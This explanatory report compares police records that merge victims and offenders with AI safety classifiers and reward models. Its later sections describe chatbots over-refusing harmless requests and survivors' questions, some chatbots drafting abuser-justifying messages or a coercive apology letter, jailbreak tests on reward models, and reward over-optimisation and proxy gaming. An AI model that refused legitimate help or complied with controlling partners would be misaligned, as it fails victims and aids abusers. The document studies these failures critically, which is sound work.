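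Even a prediction target that captures the right role can be a poor guide to who will benefit from help. READI's algorithm found men with higher predicted risk than the outreach workers did, but violence fell only among outreach referrals who also had high predicted risk. The outreach workers may have picked men who were readier to change, or known things that weren't in police files. Ideally, an agency would predict the difference its help would make. That is much harder because, as Guerdan and colleagues point out, data record only what happened under the option somebody chose. If an outreach worker moves a man to a safer flat and nobody shoots him, he gets the same label as if he had never been in danger.

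Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, argue for judging predictive systems by the decisions and outcomes they lead to, as well as by accuracy. They cite an early-warning system for school dropouts in Wisconsin. An observational study found that it had little or no effect on students' success.

### What could replace a merged label?

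The most obvious replacement is a separate outcome for each role, with one model predicting who will be shot and another predicting who will shoot someone. An agency can still combine the outcomes when it wants to offer help to both groups, but it can't split a merged label afterwards. The offender model would have far fewer cases to learn from, and its labels would depend on police decisions. Among the people with scores in Heller and colleagues' test, the police recorded 2,827 as shot and arrested 596 for shootings. More than four in five people with a "victim or arrestee" label would therefore have been victims, so someone who took the label to mean "dangerous" would usually be wrong.

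Agencies can also record a person's role in each event instead of giving the person one permanent label. Heller and colleagues used data of this kind, counting each person's arrests and victimisations separately by type of crime and how recent they were. Linking the entries takes careful work. Some of the Chicago victim records had no date of birth, which made it harder to tell whether two records belonged to the same person. Partly for that reason, the researchers left out people with only one recorded victimisation and no recent arrest. Recording roles in this detail is of little use unless the summary that an officer sees also keeps them apart.

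When officers can't tell who did what, the form should let them say so. If the form had included an "unknown" option, the officers who attended Tracey and Celina's fight in Victoria would not have had to name either woman as the perpetrator. But officers in a hurry might choose "unknown" to avoid asking questions, and a victim may need a quick decision to get a protection order.

Analysts can also distort a model by dropping the unknown cases. Suppose that in each of 100 incidents one partner speaks little English, and that this partner is the victim in 80 and the perpetrator in 20. Officers mark 40 of the 80 as unknown because they have no interpreter, and label the other 60 incidents correctly. The remaining data show the partner who speaks little English as the perpetrator in 20 of 60 cases, or 33%, when the true figure is 20%, even though every remaining label is correct. Agencies therefore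 need to follow up at least a random sample of the unknowns.

In cases that officers do decide, it would help to record who assigned the role and on what evidence. "Suspect, according to her husband; officer did not speak to her" rests on weaker evidence than "suspect, on video". The ICO's checklist for law enforcement already includes recording the source of personal information. If sources were recorded, a reviewer could see when three agencies were all repeating one officer's judgement, and an analyst could compare error rates between cases where officers heard both sides and cases where they heard only one. But this would add paperwork at the scene, and some sources, such as informants, need protection.

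Finally, an agency can decide not to predict at all. This makes sense if no available action fits the prediction target, or if nobody can find out whether the predictions were right. People may still be treated unequally, because an organisation without a model usually relies on some mix of fixed priority rules and staff discretion. Liu, Raji and colleagues call what it would do without a model the "bureaucratic counterfactual". In READI, the alternative was referral by outreach workers, who knew things that weren't in the police data. At every level of predicted risk, the men they referred were later involved in gun violence more often than the men the algorithm referred. But outreach workers could refer only people they knew of, and programme staff often reported filtering out high-risk men who didn't seem "ready", so without the algorithm some of the men in most danger would have got no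 offer.

### Is it artificial to separate the roles?

The same young men can be both shooters and shooting victims, so a database that forces each person to be either a "victim" or an "offender" is artificial. That doesn't justify a merged label, which can't distinguish a man who has been both from a bystander hit by a stray bullet. Recording each person's role separately for each event preserves that distinction without requiring anyone to decide what sort of person he is.

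The objection is stronger within a single event, as when two men fight and each says the other started it, or when a gang makes a boy carry drugs. In such cases the role is partly a judgement, while facts such as who had which injuries, who called the police and who was holding the knife are often clearer. An agency can record those facts and enter the role separately as somebody's assessment, with "both" and "unknown" as options. A later court or reviewer can then change the assessment without rewriting the facts.

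### The legal duty to tell people apart

Article 6 of EU Directive 2016/680, which covers personal data in policing and criminal justice, already requires member states to provide for a clear distinction between categories such as suspects, convicted people, victims and other parties, including witnesses. Britain has a similar rule in section 38 of the Data Protection Act 2018, *Part 3 Law enforcement processing* (2018). Its categories include people who "may be" victims and those suspected of being about to commit an offence.

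Section 38 also requires police to separate facts from personal assessments as far as possible. When police send data to another agency, they must include what the recipient needs to judge how accurate, complete and reliable the data are. If the data later turn out to be wrong, police must tell the recipient.

The duty to separate categories applies only "where relevant and as far as possible" under British law, and the EU wording is almost the same. Both laws list the categories only as examples. According to the ICO's *Categorisation of individuals*, one person may be an offender in one case and a victim in another, and police need procedures to distinguish the two. If investigators seize a large dataset, they need to categorise only the parts relevant to the investigation. The legal paper *The Law Enforcement Directive* lists sorting witnesses, suspects and victims among the conceptual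 problems that leave it unclear how the EU rules should work in practice.

Neither provision mentions risk scores or prediction targets, but a score attached to a named person is personal data, so the duty arguably covers it. A police force could reply that the distinction isn't "relevant" if it uses the score only to offer everyone the same help, but that defence would be much weaker if it also used the score to choose whom to prosecute. The ICO's order over the Gangs Matrix suggests a regulator would take the difference seriously.

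Europol, the EU's police agency, works under its own regulation, which was stricter and let it analyse data only about listed categories of people: suspects and convicted people, potential future criminals, their contacts and associates, victims, witnesses and informants. But national police forces were sending it datasets so large that nobody knew who was in them. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU bodies handle personal data, opened an inquiry in 2019 and admonished Europol in 2020.

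Europol responded with something like an "unknown" value. According to the EDPS's *Decision on the retention by Europol of datasets lacking Data Subject Categorisation* (2022), the sender had to mark whether the categorisation was "Completed", "Not Completed" or "Not Applicable". Only a few trained staff could open the incomplete data, and nobody was allowed to use them in analysis or share them. But Europol refused to set a maximum retention period, arguing that criminal networks can operate for more than ten years and that later information may show who somebody in an old dataset was. The EDPS replied that Europol could then keep data for years on people with no established link to crime. In January 2022 it ordered Europol to categorise new data within six months or erase them, and allowed twelve months for data Europol already held.

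Europol had given these people no category at all, which is a different fault from confusing victims with suspects. But the case shows that an "unknown" label needs a deadline and limits on its use, or it can become permanent.

An amended Europol regulation with new rules for uncategorised data took effect on 28 June 2022, days before the order's first six-month deadline. According to Agence Europe's *Retroactive data processing*, the EDPS challenged two of its provisions in court, arguing that they retroactively legalised Europol's earlier practice. The EU's General Court dismissed the case as inadmissible in September 2023 because the provisions didn't directly affect the EDPS, according to Agence Europe's *Protection of personal data, General Court of EU dismisses as inadmissible*. The court therefore didn't decide whether the provisions were lawful.

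In Britain, the Data (Use and Access) Act became law in June 2025, and the ICO put its guidance on categorisation under review as a result. The official text of section 38 lists no amendments, so the duty itself appears unchanged. In December 2025, the European Commission's *Bericht der Kommission an das Europäische Parlament und den Rat* (2025) reviewed Europol's new powers. A Commission staff document on the same powers still has a section on "remaining challenges" in categorising people.

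## Do reward models and AI safety classifiers make the same error?

Some AI moderation systems make a similar error, flagging people who describe or quote abuse as though they were the abusers. Nobody knows whether reward models do the same, since no published study appears to have trained one on labels like "party to violence" or on records that name the victim as the perpetrator. The closest evidence comes from a public dataset of human preferences that combines two different standards under one label.

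### How a topic becomes a verdict

A safety classifier is a model that marks text as safe or unsafe. Social networks use them to remove posts, and chatbot developers use them as "guardrails" to block certain questions and answers. What counts as unsafe depends on raters' judgments or a written policy, either of which may be based on topic.

Suppose a chatbot receives two messages, "He says he'll kill me if I leave" and "I'll kill her if she leaves". A rater who has to choose a topic would label both "violence". That label is accurate, just as "party to violence" was accurate for people who had been shot. It becomes a problem if a developer trains a system to refuse every message with that label, because the first message comes from someone who needs help.

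*PsychoSafe* (2026), a project to make chatbots' refusals more supportive, defines one of its risk categories as "prompts involving sexual violence or exploitation". Refusals in this category must withhold assistance while emphasising consent and the protection of potential victims. Read literally, the category includes a rape victim who asks what to do next, though this is presumably unintended. The policy in *UniSAFE* (2026), a safety benchmark for multimodal models, makes this mistake less likely. Under that policy, a system should not depict or endorse assault, but it can share resources for survivors and analyse warning signs.

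Safety training can make a model refuse harmless requests even when every label is right. Developers train the model on harmful questions paired with refusals, and *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) explains that the model also learns to associate refusal with harmless wording in those questions. For example, a model trained to refuse "How do I secretly track my wife's phone?" may also refuse a woman who asks, "Is my husband secretly tracking my phone?" *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) reports that safety-trained models still tend to refuse requests containing words such as "kill", mainly because of the words themselves.

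Models vary widely in how often they refuse harmless prompts that look risky. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models, mostly from 2023 to early 2025, and found refusal rates on such prompts from 0.3% to 41%. Models that refused more harmless prompts were no better at refusing harmful ones (correlation −0.03). One model refused to respond to someone who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish, on the grounds that its answer might seem discriminatory.

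### Quoting abuse and committing it

By 2024 there was evidence from real posts that moderation systems penalised victims. On a neighbourhood-based social network, five widely used moderation algorithms, including the newest language models at the time, disproportionately flagged as toxic posts in which people described being targets of racism. Users disproportionately flagged these posts too, so a developer who trained a new model on their reports would probably teach it the same mistake.

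One likely cause is that people who object to abuse often repeat it. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) paired hateful or false statements with replies that rebutted them. One reply explained that a claim about Jews and greed comes from medieval stereotypes. GPT-4, the best model they tested, misclassified 20% of the replies to hate speech as making the hateful statement rather than quoting it. Asked directly whether a text was hateful, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 9% of the replies, while Perspective, a popular moderation tool, flagged 20% as toxic.

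GPT-4 did much better when the researchers explained the distinction, gave examples and told it to reason step by step. It then flagged only 1.6% of the replies, while its detection of real hate speech fell only from 80% to 78%. These models are now old. The replies also came from people arguing against hate speech and misinformation, so the results don't show how often the models flag victims who report what someone said to them.

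In *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They argue that many moderation datasets hide errors because a single "unsafe" label covers several kinds of harm. They separated three of these: offensive wording, hostile intent and practical instructions for causing harm.

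Suppose a model judges three posts, first for offensive wording and then for hostile intent. The posts are a vicious insult, a victim's account that repeats the slurs someone shouted at her, and a politely worded threat. A model that always answers "unsafe" will be right about two of the three posts on each question. But it will be right on both questions only for the insult, and it will call the victim hostile.

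GPT-5.2 made errors of this general kind on a sample of 20,000 online comments.

| What counted as unsafe | Share of all comments judged correctly | Share of unsafe comments caught |
|---|---|---|
| The dataset's original combined label | 76% | 92% |
| Offensive wording | 63% | 94% |
| Hostile intent | 91% | 33% |

It missed only 6% of the comments with offensive wording, so more than four fifths of its errors on that question must have been false alarms. Across the four models, the false alarms were often mild, joking or quoted language. GPT-5.2 missed two thirds of the comments with hostile intent, but it could still score 91% because few comments had such intent. Zhang and colleagues derived the separate labels from another model's ratings, but report that human annotators substantially agreed with the labels on a sample.

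Developers also filter text before they train a language model on it. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) examined four such filters and three guardrails, using sentences from the web that mentioned people's gender or origin. Two of the guardrails agreed moderately well with a simple list of sexual words that ignores context. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, Meta's Llama Guard marked as unsafe 38% of those that mentioned transgender people and 22% of those that mentioned cisgender people.

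Two linguistics students read 500 sentences and would have kept 91% of the text that the guardrails flagged. This is limited evidence against the guardrails, because the sample was small and the researchers had deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed. The study also looked at mentions of groups, not accounts of abuse. But if filters remove victims' accounts in the same way, a language model will have fewer of them to learn from.

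### Do chatbots turn survivors away?

The most direct test is *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues, 2026). It took questions about problems like spyware and hijacked accounts from published interviews, Reddit and Quora, and put them to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7, and two chatbots built for abuse survivors, Ruth and Aimee. All four tried to answer every question, but experts found 86% of the 268 answers they checked inaccurate, incomplete or unsafe. The chatbots often failed to warn that changing a device or an account could lead the abuser to escalate.

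However, the prompt for GPT-4o and Claude said that the person asking was a victim of partner abuse. The test therefore can't show what happens when a survivor asks her question without saying that she is a victim. If a chatbot refuses her, it may offer little other help. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that refusals concerning sexual and violent harms were the least likely, of all the kinds it studied, to come with an alternative form of help. Refusing without offering an alternative is a bad way to treat a victim, even if it may be right for a man planning an assault.

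Sometimes refusing a victim's request protects her. *Same violence, different answer* (Lyu, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch, 2026) includes an invented message from a woman whose boyfriend wants to track her phone. She asks for help writing a letter in which she apologises for saying no, promises to comply and takes all the blame. The letter would in a sense swap the roles of victim and perpetrator, since the woman under pressure would be confessing to the wrong.

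The researchers sent versions of this message to seven models in nine languages in June and July 2026. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 never wrote the letter. The other five wrote it in 30% of their English replies and 80% of their Chinese ones. Many of these replies correctly identified the problem but still wrote what the controlling partner wanted. One from Gemini, for example, described the boyfriend's argument as manipulation and then drafted a letter agreeing to the tracking.

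The boyfriend's excuse also affected how often the five models declined to write the letter. They declined 45% of the time when he cited only love and 67% of the time when he said he wanted to keep her safe. When he said that an ex had hurt and cheated on him, they again declined 45% of the time, so they refused a controlling man who presented himself as a victim no more often than one who cited only love.

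The same researchers also found that some chatbots were too helpful to abusers. *The Domestic Unprotected Zone* (Lyu, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch, 2026) tested six chatbots in December 2025 by asking them to write messages in which an abuser justifies acts such as tracking, threats or sharing intimate images. Four of the chatbots refused fewer than 1% of the 1,600 requests. ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused most.

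The researchers then gave those two chatbots 300 pairs of requests that were identical except for the victim's relationship to the abuser. One chatbot was 4.4 times as likely to comply when the victim was a wife or other partner as when she was a stranger or acquaintance, and the other was 10.8 times as likely. The pairs overrepresented the kinds of request that had got through before, so they don't show how often this happens in general. But they do show that a detail which should make no difference changed the answer in the abuser's favour.

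### Can language models tell who did what to whom?

"Anna hit Ben" and "Ben hit Anna" have the same words and grammar but reverse the roles. In *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) examined how four language models represent such differences internally. Overall, the similarity between two sentences' representations depended on grammar and not on whether the same person had acted in both. Some components of the models did reliably capture who did what, but this information affected the models' representations less than it affects people's judgements of similarity. Those were older models, and the experiment didn't test whether they answered questions about the roles correctly.

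In *Gender Disparities in LLM-Based Intimate Partner Violence Detection*, Prama, Fudolig and colleagues (2026) directly tested how AI models judge abuse. They took 475 Reddit posts with a clear victim and perpetrator and rewrote each to cover all four gender combinations. They asked four models, from OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, whether the posts described partner violence.

OpenAI's model found violence in 16.2% of the stories in which a man mistreated a woman, but in only 12.2% of those in which a woman mistreated a man. In all four models, making the perpetrator female significantly reduced the odds of a "yes". The published Google rates for two women and for two men are identical in all ten categories, which looks like a copying error, so the Google results are best read with some caution.

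The study had no expert judgements to compare the answers with, so it can't show which were right. But the events in each story stayed the same, so who the models identified as a perpetrator partly depended on gender. This bias is the opposite of the main concern in Victoria, where services complained that police recorded abused women as perpetrators, so developers shouldn't assume that a model's errors about roles will resemble those of the police.

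### When a victim and an abuser ask the same question

A woman who suspects her husband of tracking her might ask, "How can someone track a phone without its owner knowing?" Her husband might ask the same question. If the message contains nothing else, no classifier can tell which of them sent it, however much data its developers have.

Suppose that, of every 100 people who send this message, 90 are worried about their own phones and 10 want to spy on someone. Refusing them all would leave the 90 without help, while answering them all in full would give the other 10 instructions for spying.

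Some classifiers have a label for doubtful cases. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard can mark a text "controversial" if its safety depends on the context, a bit like the "unknown" option that would have helped the officers in Victoria. The label is useful only if the people who receive it keep it separate from "safe" and "unsafe". Stranisci and colleagues counted "controversial" as "unsafe" in their main comparisons.

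A chatbot can do more than accept or refuse a request. It can explain how users can check their own phones for tracking without explaining how to install spyware on someone else's. This gives the worried woman most of what she needs and her husband very little, although he may learn what she will look for. The chatbot can also warn her that removing the spyware might alert him.

Another option is to ask whose phone it is, though people can lie. Prakash and colleagues included some questions that seemed to come from would-be abusers, such as one asking for spyware that works on a recent iPhone. All four chatbots gave answers that could have helped an abuser, and Ruth and Aimee answered two thirds of these questions. Anyone can claim to be a victim, so that claim shouldn't be enough to get instructions for secretly monitoring another adult.

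That rule will sometimes fail a real victim. A woman who asks how to locate her ex-husband's phone may want to know whether a violent man is near her home. The chatbot could help her make a safety plan, but it would still withhold what she asked for.

### What a reward model learns when the role is missing

Raters who compare answers to the phone question don't know who asked it either. Some may picture a victim and others an abuser. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects raters' choices but isn't in the reward model's input. The person a rater has in mind fits that definition, though the paper didn't study victims and abusers.

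They prove that the standard method then ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that raters prefer it to each answer on the list, with its comparison to itself counted as one half. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between random pairs of answers and a reward model that can give any answer any score.

Suppose that 60% of raters picture a victim and 40% picture an abuser, and that each rater prefers the answer that would be better for the person they picture. The values below are invented.

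| Answer | Value if a victim asked | Value if an abuser asked | Average value | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions for tracking | 3 | −20 | −6.2 | 57% |
| How to check your own phone | 2 | −1 | 0.8 | 50% |
| Refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 43% |

Full instructions beat each of the other answers 60% of the time, so their Borda count is (0.5 + 0.6 + 0.6) / 3, or 57%. The reward model will rank them first, although they are by far the worst answer on average. The raters who pictured an abuser had a much stronger reason for their choice, but a comparison doesn't record how strong the reason was.

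If full instructions did much less harm when given to an abuser, with a value of −2 instead of −20, their average value would be 1.0 and they would be the best answer. Every rater would still make the same choices, so the reward model would not change. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method that uses only comparisons can always rank answers by average value. The merged police label had the same problem, since two very different populations could produce identical records.

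Hidden context generally leaves the ranking right if it adds the same kind of random variation to every answer. It is most dangerous when one answer matters enormously to a minority. In Siththaranjan and colleagues' example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' preferences. Most customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which greatly harms the few who need it.

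### Two standards in one preference dataset

Anthropic's public HH-RLHF dataset contains a real case of hidden context. For half of the comparisons, raters chose the more helpful and honest answer, and for the other half they chose the more harmless one. When developers combine the halves, "preferred" can mean either. The combined label is much like other merged labels, but it merges standards of judgement instead of people's roles.

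Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half and on both together. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

| Training data | Scored the harmful answer to a jailbreak higher | Agreed with raters about which answer was more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness choices | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness choices | 3.7% | 49.5% |
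| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The model trained on both halves scored the harmful answer higher in a quarter of cases, apparently because a harmful answer to a jailbreak is often more "helpful" than a refusal. If developers know which standard each rater used, they can train two reward models and decide how to weigh the scores.

If nobody recorded the standard a rater applied, developers can still look for signs of hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that give each answer a range of possible values instead of a single score. In one version, the text accounted for 89% of the variation in value in the helpfulness data and 77% in the harmlessness data, but only 53% when they combined the two. A low figure suggests that some context is missing, but it doesn't show whether that context is the rater's standard, the rater's identity or the role of the person who asked.

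None of this shows that raters penalise victims. To find out, an auditor would have to identify the conversations in which people report abuse and check which answers the raters preferred. No audit of a public preference dataset appears to have done this. Al Hasan and Biswas cite a 2025 audit of safety training data by Chehbouni and colleagues, which found that trade-offs between helpfulness and harmlessness can lead to different safety behaviour for different demographic groups. But a victim and an abuser can belong to the same demographic group, so this finding doesn't show whether raters penalise victims.

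### Where the comparison with police records fails

Police records and preference data have the same statistical problem, but mistakes in preference data are easier to check. A rater can read the whole text being judged, while an officer usually judges an event that is already over. If a rater marks a victim's plea as harassment, a second person can read the same words and see the mistake. But a reviewer who wants to know which partner attacked the other needs evidence from outside the police file.

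Developers can also ask raters again, as Chew and colleagues recommend, whereas nobody can rerun a fight to see who started it. In the study of apology letters, two groups of native speakers who had worked on gender-based violence coded 542 replies separately, then discussed every disagreement until they agreed.

If the text leaves out the role, asking a second rater won't help, because that rater will also have to guess. But developers can write a new prompt that states the role and see whether the raters' choices change, while police can't run a similar test on an old incident.

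The consequences are also usually milder than those of a police error, which can cause a woman wrongly named as the perpetrator to lose her home. A bad rating doesn't lead to an arrest, and it doesn't come up in a custody hearing because it is attached to an answer, not to the person who asked. A survivor whom a chatbot refuses can rephrase her question or call a helpline, although she may not know that she should, and an abuser may be watching her phone.

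An officer's mistake mainly affects the people in one incident, while developers use a reward model to train a system that may talk to millions of people. If the reward model scores refusals higher whenever someone mentions stalking, every victim who brings it up could get a worse answer.

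## What happens when a system is optimised against such a label?

A flawed score usually does more damage when a system acts to raise it than when somebody only reads it. Suppose a reward model overrates one answer in ten. Most of its estimates will be fine if developers use it to judge the quality of ordinary answers, but if they use it to choose which answer a chatbot gives, the chatbot will mostly give overrated answers, because those score highest.

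### Choosing the best of several answers

The simplest way to optimise against a reward model is best-of-n. A chatbot writes n answers, the reward model scores them and the user sees the highest-scoring one.

This example assumes a reward model that always ranks a refusal above a helpful answer when a victim asks for help, though nobody has shown that real reward models do this. Before selection, the chatbot refuses 10% of the time. When the reward model chooses among n answers, the victim gets help only if none of them is a refusal, so the chance of a refusal is 1 − 0.9^n. The last column of the table shows a milder error, where a refusal outranks only the worse half of the helpful answers.

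| Answers written (n) | Refused, if refusals always rank first | Refused, if refusals rank in the middle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 4 | 34% | 5% |
| 16 | 81% | under 0.01% |

The chatbot is the same in every row. Choosing from more answers leaves more victims without help under the first error, but almost eliminates refusals under the second, because a larger set of answers nearly always includes at least one of the better helpful answers.

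An ordinary accuracy test could easily miss the first error. If two answers to a victim's request are picked at random, only 18% of pairs contain one refusal and one helpful answer, so the reward model could still rank the other 82% correctly. If victims' requests made up 1% of the test, the error would lower overall accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points.

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) explains the general pattern. As the number of answers to choose from grows, the chosen answer comes from a smaller group of top scorers. With 64 answers, it comes from the top 1% nearly half the time. The paper proves that choosing from more answers can make the result worse only if true quality falls somewhere as the score rises. In one of its simulated failures, the scores still had a rank accuracy of 83%.

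They also tested 65 combinations of real tasks and reward models, with 32 answers to each prompt. Failures at the top were rare and all occurred in code generation. This is reassuring, but the tasks had answers that a computer could check, unlike a victim's request for help.

In another experiment, the same researchers had reward models score maths answers without the question. With one reward model, the correctness of the selected answer then peaked at 4 candidate answers instead of 64, and by 256 it had fallen six percentage points from its peak. But there was no clear decline on a second set of maths problems, or when the researchers masked the question instead of leaving it out. Selecting from more answers can therefore reduce correctness when context is missing, but it doesn't always do so.

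Reinforcement learning builds the preference for refusals into the chatbot. The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model limits the effect. If every refusal scores g points above every helpful answer and the penalty has strength β, the best policy under the penalty has

odds of refusing = (0.1 / 0.9) × e^(g/β)

With g at 1 and β at 0.5, the chatbot refuses 45% of victims. With a weaker penalty of 0.2, it refuses 94%.

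### When the proxy leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses a more general version of the problem. In its model, people value L different things and always prefer more of each. Resources are limited, so eventually having more of one thing means having less of another. A designer gives a robot a proxy that counts only some of these things, and the robot keeps changing the world to raise the proxy.

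If the robot ever settles on a final state, everything the proxy omits will be at its minimum. Otherwise the robot could reduce one of those things a little more and use the freed resources to raise the proxy further.

One of their examples is a website that recommends content. Its value is the sum of ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, and the squares of these four numbers can't add up to more than 100. Suppose the proxy counts only ad revenue and engagement quality, and the site starts with the values in the first row below.

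| Stage | Revenue and quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Highest possible proxy | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the proxy and the true value rise together, so early results would make the proxy look like a good choice. By the end, the site is worse than it was at the start.

In their main theorem, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell go further and show that, under stronger assumptions, true value will eventually fall below any given level. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad, as tends to happen when each thing has diminishing returns. At least one thing the proxy omits must also be able to fall low enough to outweigh the gains, and the robot must push the proxy as high as possible.

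The chatbot example doesn't meet all of these conditions. A chatbot can't refuse more than 100% of victims, so the harm from refusals has a limit. But the more basic result still describes the example well. The reward model doesn't reward helping victims, and refusing them raises the score, so help falls towards zero.

A merged police label is a slightly different case because it does count victims, but doesn't distinguish them from offenders. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) studies a related confusion, between a goal and a step on the way to it, and shows that even a small amount can greatly change what a system does. In its main example, reaching the goal earns a large reward but is followed by a long wait before the next chance. If the proxy gives even a twentieth of that reward for being one step short of the goal, a system maximises the proxy by staying there forever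 and never reaching the goal.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider stopping the robot from changing anything the proxy omits. They also consider letting people revise the proxy regularly, before the robot has gone too far. Either remedy would help victims only if somebody noticed that the reward model failed to account for them.

In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) prove that, under certain conditions, a system that passes an idealised form of alignment training would still be catastrophic if it optimised hard enough. They favour designs that limit optimisation, such as quantilisers, which pick at random from the better-scoring options instead of always taking the top-scoring one. A chatbot that picked at random from the top half of its answers would refuse 20% of the victims in the example, which is far better than 81% but still twice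 the rate with no selection.

### Experiments on over-optimisation

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how true quality changes as a system optimises against a reward model. Human ratings were too expensive for this, so the researchers replaced them with ratings from a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They trained smaller proxy reward models on the gold model's labels for 100,000 pairs of answers, optimised language models against the proxies, and scored the results with the gold model.

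The gold score first rose and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the optimised system has moved from its starting point. The gold score's gain was close to

best-of-n: d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × log d)

where α and β depend on things like the size of the proxy (this β is not the strength of the penalty). For best-of-n, the gain peaks when d reaches α/2β and is gone when d reaches α/β. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using up to 1,000 answers per prompt, then confirmed that it worked for up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data gave better results. A penalty on drift worked much like stopping the training early, and didn't improve the gold score that the system could reach at a given distance.

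More recently, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the amount of preference data matters. With M comparisons and a limit K on the KL divergence, the achievable gain grows roughly with

√(the smaller of log M and K)

Experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons confirmed this. The achievable gain therefore grows very slowly with more data. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles log M but raises the achievable gain by only about 41%. Letting the system drift further than the data support risks over-optimisation.

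These experiments probably understate the problem with a mislabelled target. The gold model both supplied the labels and scored the results, so the labels were right by definition, and the proxies failed only because they learned those labels imperfectly. Aouad and colleagues allow for random mistakes in the labels, but not for a mistake that all the annotators share. If annotators consistently preferred refusals, a gold model trained on their choices would score refusals higher, and the scores could keep rising while fewer and fewer victims got help.

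*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) notes that combining several reward models reduces this kind of exploitation without eliminating it, and proposes scoring unusual answers more pessimistically. But reward models trained on the same labels would probably all score refusals higher, so combining them wouldn't help much. Pessimism about unusual answers wouldn't help much either, because refusals are common.

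Collecting new comparisons might not help once the chatbot refuses every time, because both answers in each pair would be refusals and raters would have no helpful answer to choose.

### How police attention becomes data

Police forecasts can also affect the data that later forecasts depend on. Officers use a score to decide where to look, they record what they find, and the records become labels for the next model.

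In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) studied this using drug crime in Oakland, California. They estimated where drug users lived by combining a national health survey with a simulated population that matched the city's demographics. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest.

Lum and Isaac then ran a published algorithm from PredPol, a company that sold crime-forecasting software, on the police records for each day of 2011. It would have sent police to the areas that already had the most records. It would have subjected Black residents to targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was similar in the two groups. In a further simulation, they assumed that officers found 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added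 those crimes to the data. The crime it predicted became increasingly concentrated in the places it had already selected.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains the loop with an urn of coloured balls, where each colour stands for a neighbourhood. Every day, someone draws a ball to decide where to send the only officer, then puts it back. If the officer finds a crime, that neighbourhood gets another ball. A neighbourhood with more balls gets more visits, so it has more chances to gain balls, even if its crime rate is no higher.

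If visits find crime 10% of the time in one neighbourhood and 11% in the other, the model eventually sends the officer only to the second. Ensign and colleagues also simulated the two Oakland areas with the most recorded drug incidents. An allocation based on estimated drug use would have sent 56.7% of the police to the first area, but the model ended up sending all of them there.

Crimes that residents report weaken the loop, because the reports come in regardless of where the officer is. When reported and discovered crimes have equal weight, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives the first Oakland area about 60% of the police, much closer to the correct share.

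They also propose discarding more of the crimes found in places police visit more often. If police go to one of two districts with equal crime 90% of the time, and to the other 10% of the time, they will find nine times as much crime in the first as in the other. Discarding 90% of the crimes found in the first district and 10% of those found in the other makes the totals equal. This correction assumes that officers find crime at its true rate wherever they go, and it can't fix a record that names the wrong person.

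### Criticisms and newer evidence

These simulations don't show that any real police system ran out of control. The news organisation The Markup (2021) pointed out that Lum and Isaac didn't use PredPol's actual predictions. Other critics objected that PredPol didn't forecast drug crime, that it used crime reports instead of arrests, and that people don't always take drugs where they live.

Lum replied in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the human rights research group HRDAG. The Oakland data did include crime reports that led to no arrest, and about 65% of the incidents involved possession, which is more likely than dealing to happen near home. Lum and Isaac had chosen drug crime because health surveys offered an independent check. Crime reports can be biased too, since some communities report less than others. These are good answers, but the 20% increase was still assumed,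 not measured.

The main evidence on the other side comes from a randomised trial in three Los Angeles police divisions. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) compared days when officers followed an algorithm's maps with days when they followed an analyst's. The proportions of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested didn't differ significantly. Arrests inside the target areas roughly doubled on the algorithm's days, but those areas also had more crime, and arrests per crime were no higher. The algorithm used reports of burglary and car theft, which mostly come from victims.

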